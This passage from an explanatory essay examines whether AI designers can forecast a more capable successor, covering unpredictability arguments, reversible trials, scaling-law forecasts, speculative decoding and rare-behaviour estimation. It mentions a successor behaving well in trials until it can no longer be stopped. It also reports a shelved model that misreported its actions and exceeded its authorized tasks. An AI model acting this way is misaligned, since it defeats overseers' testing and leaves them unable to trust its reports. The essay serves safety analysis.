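Yampolskiy presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as a theorem and argues for it by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict the program's decisions must be as smart as the program. Someone with a faster computer and a copy of the program could read off its decisions without understanding any of them. The proof is more convincing when applied to a person without such help, but even then it shows only that some of the decisions are unpredictable.

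Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This may hold for actions, but under the chess rating formula, results become more predictable as the gap between players widens. The stronger player's expected score rises from 0.5 against an equal toward 1 against much weaker opponents.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because some systems are safe whatever they choose. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, but none of the legal moves could hurt anyone. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent that acts in the wider world, where many routes to a goal have harmful side effects. Even there, some things are predictable. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who would use the laws of physics to rule out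 some futures. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that people who shape a superintelligence's values could use them to predict what kind of world it will bring about.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Yampolskiy's pessimism, but they reject an earlier argument from the halting problem because it would also rule out reliable calculators. Their own argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. They add that if a simple procedure could predict whether a system is safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and so predict its own deliberation. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

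The first premise is too broad if it covers every property of the result. We can know in advance that a chess program that considers only legal moves will choose a legal one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that safety depends on the deliberation itself, since an intelligent agent may weigh reasons for and against causing harm. The designer would then have to keep harmful options out of the deliberation, which is much harder with a trained model than with a chess program.

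They also assume that the procedure must be simpler than the system it predicts, and doubt that a procedure could need more computation than that system without being intelligent itself. But program analysers such as Astrée can do a lot of computation without anything like general intelligence. It's unclear whether such an analyser could establish anything useful about a large trained model.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since people can predict with some confidence that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They still doubt that such forecasts will be good enough. They cite the *good regulator theorem*, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. The theorem shows only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state in the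 same way, which a thermostat can do without containing a copy of the room. Their demand for forecasts with proven error margins is harder to answer, because nobody has a general method for making such forecasts about large trained models.

### Trying the successor on small tasks

A designer could skip the forecast, give the successor a small task and undo the effects if something goes wrong. The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, was a trial in small steps. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses it to show how much such a trial can depend on theory.

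Enrico Fermi's team had built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, with a neutron-absorbing rod in it. They pulled the rod out six inches at a time, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the number would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had increased about 16,000-fold.

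Someone with only the earlier readings would have expected the number of neutrons to level off again. Fermi also needed theory to know how fast it would grow. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, which kept the growth slow. Without this delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, leaving little time to put the rod back.

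Before running a successor, the designer has to know that the trial is reversible. This is also a forecast, but it can be much easier than predicting what the successor will do. If the successor can only change files on one isolated machine, and the designer has a backup, the designer doesn't need to know which files it will change. But restoring a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked secret, so the designer does need to know that the successor can't send anything out.

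Like any sample of runs, trials can also miss failures that are rare or appear only when conditions change. Small tasks can't show what the successor would do with more time, more money or wider access, and it may get the chance to do serious harm only when it has them.

A successor pursuing a goal may work around whatever stands in its way. Yudkowsky contrasts such an agent with a nuclear reactor, whose uranium bricks don't try to push the control rod back out. If the successor can tell a trial from real use, it may behave well until the designer can no longer undo what it does.

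## How well do cheap forecasts of larger AI models work?

If the successor is a large AI model, even a small trial requires training it first, which takes far more computation than running it once. Developers therefore train several smaller models by the same method, measure them, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger size.

Nothing in mathematics guarantees that the curve will continue, so these forecasts have to be judged on their past accuracy. They are best at predicting a model's average error on text and less reliable for test scores. There is little evidence that they can predict what a larger model will do in a particular situation.

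### Training loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss*, measured in *nats*, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better models have lower losses. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Loss usually falls smoothly as developers use more compute, which they count in *FLOPs*, single additions or multiplications. A common formula is

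*L*(*C*) = *a*·*C*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the training compute and the developer chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the small models. The first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose *c* is 1.5 nats, and the first term is 1 nat at 10²⁰ FLOPs and shrinks by 30 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. The losses at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs are then 2.5, 2.2 and 1.99 nats, and the formula gives 1.84 at 10²³. A curve without the constant, fitted to the first and last of these losses, gives 1.78 at 10²³, which is close. But at 10²⁶ the formula gives 1.62 and the curve gives 1.26, which is below the 1.5 nats that no model can beat.

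*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same problem in Pythia, a public family of language models. A curve without the constant, fitted to the five smallest models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), underestimates the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.5 nats. Adding the constant cuts the average forecasting error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22 per cent to 6 per cent for models trained on one version of the data and to 10 per cent for models trained on the other.

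GPT-4 is the best-known early case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no numerical error. It also doesn't say how many small models it trained, but a hundred of the largest would have taken at most 1 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

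Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since published a forecast and its error. It trained a series of models named Delphi and registered its forecast of the largest one's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOPs to train, and Marin says the forecast used 300 times less compute.

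That ratio seems to compare the large run with the largest of the small ones, which took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 81 Delphi runs of up to this size. If all 81 had been that large, together they would have taken nearly a quarter of the large run's compute. Many were much smaller, so the true share is lower, but probably still several times 1/300.

*Meta Models* also compares several ways of forecasting seven larger Delphi runs from the 81 small ones. One is the Chinchilla formula, which DeepMind published in 2022 and which has separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

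*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

A plain fit of this formula missed by 0.149 nats on average, which means it was about 16 per cent off in the probability the model typically gives the right token. Marin's own forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats, or about 2 per cent. The most accurate method used a general-purpose prediction model to correct the formula's errors and missed by an average of 0.009 nats, but it had the advantage of being developed after the results were public.

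Loss curves also work for models that aren't trained on language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits one to models of particle-physics data, then forecasts the losses of five models trained later with up to 113 times the largest training compute in the fit. The worst forecast was 0.66 per cent off.

Other forecasts are much less accurate. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a formula fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8 per cent. The paper describes this as transferring "cleanly", but in the example above, an 8 per cent error on a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.2 nats, or two thirds of the improvement from ten times as much compute.

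### The cost of a good curve

The quality of a loss forecast depends heavily on how well developers tune the small models' settings, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much the weights change at each update. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no trend was visible. With 64, the trend was clear but the forecasts were weak, and they needed 256 to get an accurate curve.

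All this tuning can take more compute than the run it is meant to forecast. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings at each of four sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million) would take about a third of the compute of a billion-parameter run, but more than five times the compute of a run with 268 million parameters. That comparison is a little unfair, because finding the best settings for the larger model would also take several runs.

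For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same small runs would take only about a thirty-thousandth of the compute. But the curve would have to extend to a model about 3,000 times larger than any in the fit, and Lourie and colleagues found that small errors grow quickly when extrapolating that far. They fitted several curves, each to a different random sample of 128 runs at every size. The curves were similar near the data but gave widely varying values for the constant *c*, which determines most of the forecast for a very large model. Lourie and colleagues trust their curves over about one order of magnitude in model size.

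A developer also has to choose the large model's settings, and often can't try many of them. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) used models of up to about a billion parameters to forecast the best settings for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were off by an average of 28 per cent for the learning rate and 10 per cent for the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. All the forecasts fell within the expected margins of error, but the larger model was less than twice the size of the largest model used to make them.

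In all of these studies, people forecast a stronger model by applying a formula that has worked before to measurements of weaker models. The weaker models don't make the forecast themselves, and people could use the formula without knowing how any of the models produce their answers.

### Test scores

A designer usually cares more about what a model can do than about its loss, but test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. A test score summarizes many outputs, so forecasting the score doesn't predict any one of them.

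Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. On a test with 200 problems, the 50 per cent model would probably score zero, and so would a far weaker one, so a forecaster would have no trend to extend from their scores.

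OpenAI tried to avoid this problem when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It predicted the average logarithm of the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that solve a problem. On this scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent. OpenAI based the forecasts on small models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for only one group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

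This method only works if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast abilities that only the large model has. OpenAI also found that the trend reversed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

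A model's loss is often a poor guide to its score on a particular test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and compared each model's score with its loss. Only 18 of the tests, or 39 per cent, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used similar training data.

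The 39 per cent figure counts only tests that closely follow a simple trend. Some of the other 61 per cent may still be possible to forecast, because even a sudden jump may follow a more complicated curve. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, measured forecasting errors directly. The errors were under 10 per cent for more than half the tasks, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

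Making a test easier can reveal a trend among models that would otherwise score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. Without hints, models in the Delphi series scored close to zero on GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic problems, until training compute reached 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7 per cent.

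They then fitted one curve to all the scores, with and without hints. Leaving out its upper and lower limits, the formula is

score = σ(β₁·log₁₀ *C* + β₂·*H* + β₃), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The hint size *H* is the share of the solution the model can see. A larger hint has the same kind of effect as more compute, so small models' scores with hints help predict how a larger model will score without hints.

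For example, suppose a small model scores 12 per cent when given half the solution and 50 per cent when given five sixths of it. A second model, trained with ten times the compute, scores 50 per cent when given half. Ten times the compute therefore raises the score as much as another third of the solution, and a thousand times the compute raises it as much as the whole solution. With no hint, the formula predicts less than 1 per cent for the small model and 73 per cent for a model with a thousand times the compute, the same as for the small model with the full solution.

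Van Adrichem and colleagues used a version of this method to forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The researchers chose cases where only some models in a family scored zero, which is where hints should help most.

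The 3-point forecast also used a stronger model. It combined the small models' predictions for each token with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the full solution, rather than giving the small models part of a solution as a hint. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token. That is seven times the compute used to train the Delphi model whose score it helped to forecast. A designer whose successor will be stronger than any existing model has no stronger model to use this way, but can still use hints if people can write the solutions.

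### When the training method changes

A curve fitted to old models may stop working when developers change how they train new ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only the best models exceeded, then checked whether this limit held for models released later.

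On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so later models did better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. A designer could have used these curves without training anything. But the curves give the score a good developer can reach with a given amount of compute, and a particular successor may fall well short of it.

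Changing the training data can also make these forecasts unreliable. Models trained on the same data usually have similar abilities if their loss is the same, even when they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on this pattern and warn that it doesn't hold when the data changes. A designer that gives its successor new kinds of data can't assume that the old relationship between loss and test scores still applies.

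### Guessing the next words

The forecasts so far summarize a model's performance over many inputs. In *speculative decoding*, a small model forecasts a larger one's actual output, a few tokens at a time. Developers use it to make large models respond faster. *REAL Loss* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. The small *draft* model writes a few tokens, for example four.
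2. The large model reads all of them in parallel and calculates the probability it would have given each one.
3. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and supplies a replacement. If it accepts all the guesses, it adds one more token of its own.

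The procedure chooses the replacement so that every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. The large model always accepts "dog" but accepts "cat" only half the time, so "cat" appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When the large model rejects "cat", it writes "dog", which brings the probability of "dog" to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

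The overall chance of acceptance in this example is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. *LK Losses* (2026) shows that this chance always equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities, which is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of *p* and *q*. It reaches 1 only if both models give every token the same probability.

*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per round as 1 + *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₖ. Here *k* is the number of guesses and *S*ⱼ is the probability that the large model accepts at least the first *j* of them. The extra 1 is the token that the large model supplies itself. If it accepts each guess independently with probability α, an assumption that *StarSD* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Leviathan and colleagues, the average is

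1 + α + α² + … + α^*k* = (1 − α^(*k*+1)) / (1 − α).

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and four guesses per round, each round produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 tokens, or about 3.4.

Acceptances aren't fully independent, because easy tokens tend to come together. If half the rounds have an acceptance rate of 90 per cent and the other half 70 per cent, the average is still about 3.4 tokens per round. The overall rate matters more, and it can be much lower than 80 per cent. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) found rates of 52 per cent for mathematics, 54 per cent for code and 57 per cent for chat on 200 prompts. At the overall rate of 54 per cent, the same formula gives about 2.1 tokens per round for four guesses.

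The large model still runs in every round, and it does more work than it would alone. To produce 3.4 tokens, it calculates probabilities at five positions, one for each guess and one for the token it may add. That is about 50 per cent more calculation per token, not counting the draft model's work. Speculative decoding is faster because a processor that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and checking five positions needs only one fetch. The large model takes more of the steps counted in the sceptic's argument, but it takes them in parallel.

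In speculative decoding, a weaker model forecasts a stronger one, but the stronger one has to check each forecast. Without the check, errors accumulate quickly. If the large model accepts 80 per cent of drafted tokens, the chance that it would accept all of a 100-token draft is about two in ten billion. A draft model can save a lot of time when its output is checked, but a designer can't use it alone to predict exactly what a successor will write over a long run.

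### Models that predict models

A designer could instead train one model to answer questions about another's behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be. Models predicted themselves better than other models did, even when the other model was more capable. For example, GPT-4o was worse at predicting a Llama 3 model than that model was at predicting itself.

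They also checked whether a model was only repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour. They changed its behaviour by training it further on another model's answers, without training it on any new hypothetical questions. Its predictions moved toward its new behaviour, which is some evidence that it was using information about its current state.

This doesn't show that predicting a behaviour takes less computation than producing it. Predicting one character of a one-word reply takes the model about as much computation as writing the word. Predicting a feature of a thousand-token reply in a single token could save much more, but the predictions failed on more complex tasks. The models also learned from existing answers, and a designer can't collect answers from a successor before training it.

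Language models can sometimes forecast how long another model will take to run. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) tested whether they could do this from a description of the job. On 16 test configurations, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 19 per cent on average. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B, underestimated the time by 99 and 90 per cent. With five worked examples, their average errors fell only to 56 and 57 per cent. Some of the jobs used models as small as T5-small, so Claude was mostly forecasting models weaker than itself. The forecasts covered only running time, not what the models would output.

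### Rare behaviour

Before release, a developer may test a model on thousands of requests, while users will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, extends the results of a small test to a much larger number of requests. For each request, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply will show a particular unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

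If the unwanted reply is a specific text, a tester can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. The model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. For example, a reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of a quarter, has a probability of about one in a million. Calculating this takes one pass through the model, while seeing the reply by sampling would take about a million attempts.

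Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million among the first 100 requests and one in a million among the first 1,000. If each tenfold increase in requests keeps raising the highest probability a hundredfold, it will reach about 1 per cent among 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues' method uses a different scale so that the forecast can never exceed 100 per cent. They report forecasts that held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

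These forecasts assume that later requests will resemble the test requests, so they would miss Hilton's imaginary model that behaves normally until 2032. More realistic tests can help. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will have after release. But like other sampling methods, it gives imprecise estimates for rare behaviours.

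More efficient sampling is difficult too. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours. None of the earlier training methods it compared beat a simple baseline, which samples replies until it has enough examples of the behaviour and then trains the model on them. The baseline needs more replies for rarer behaviours. Estimates from a network's internal structure might avoid this sampling, but so far they have good guarantees only for random networks.

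All of these methods forecast a model's future behaviour from its own replies or probabilities. They can reduce the number of test runs, but only after someone has trained the model.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the report didn't name.

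The tests let OpenAI act before the public release, but only after it had trained the model. The press accounts don't mention any forecast of these problems from smaller models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the problems.

The new model was also better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain told the *Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A forecast of the model's loss or coding scores could have correctly predicted its greater ability without indicating that it would exceed its authority more often.
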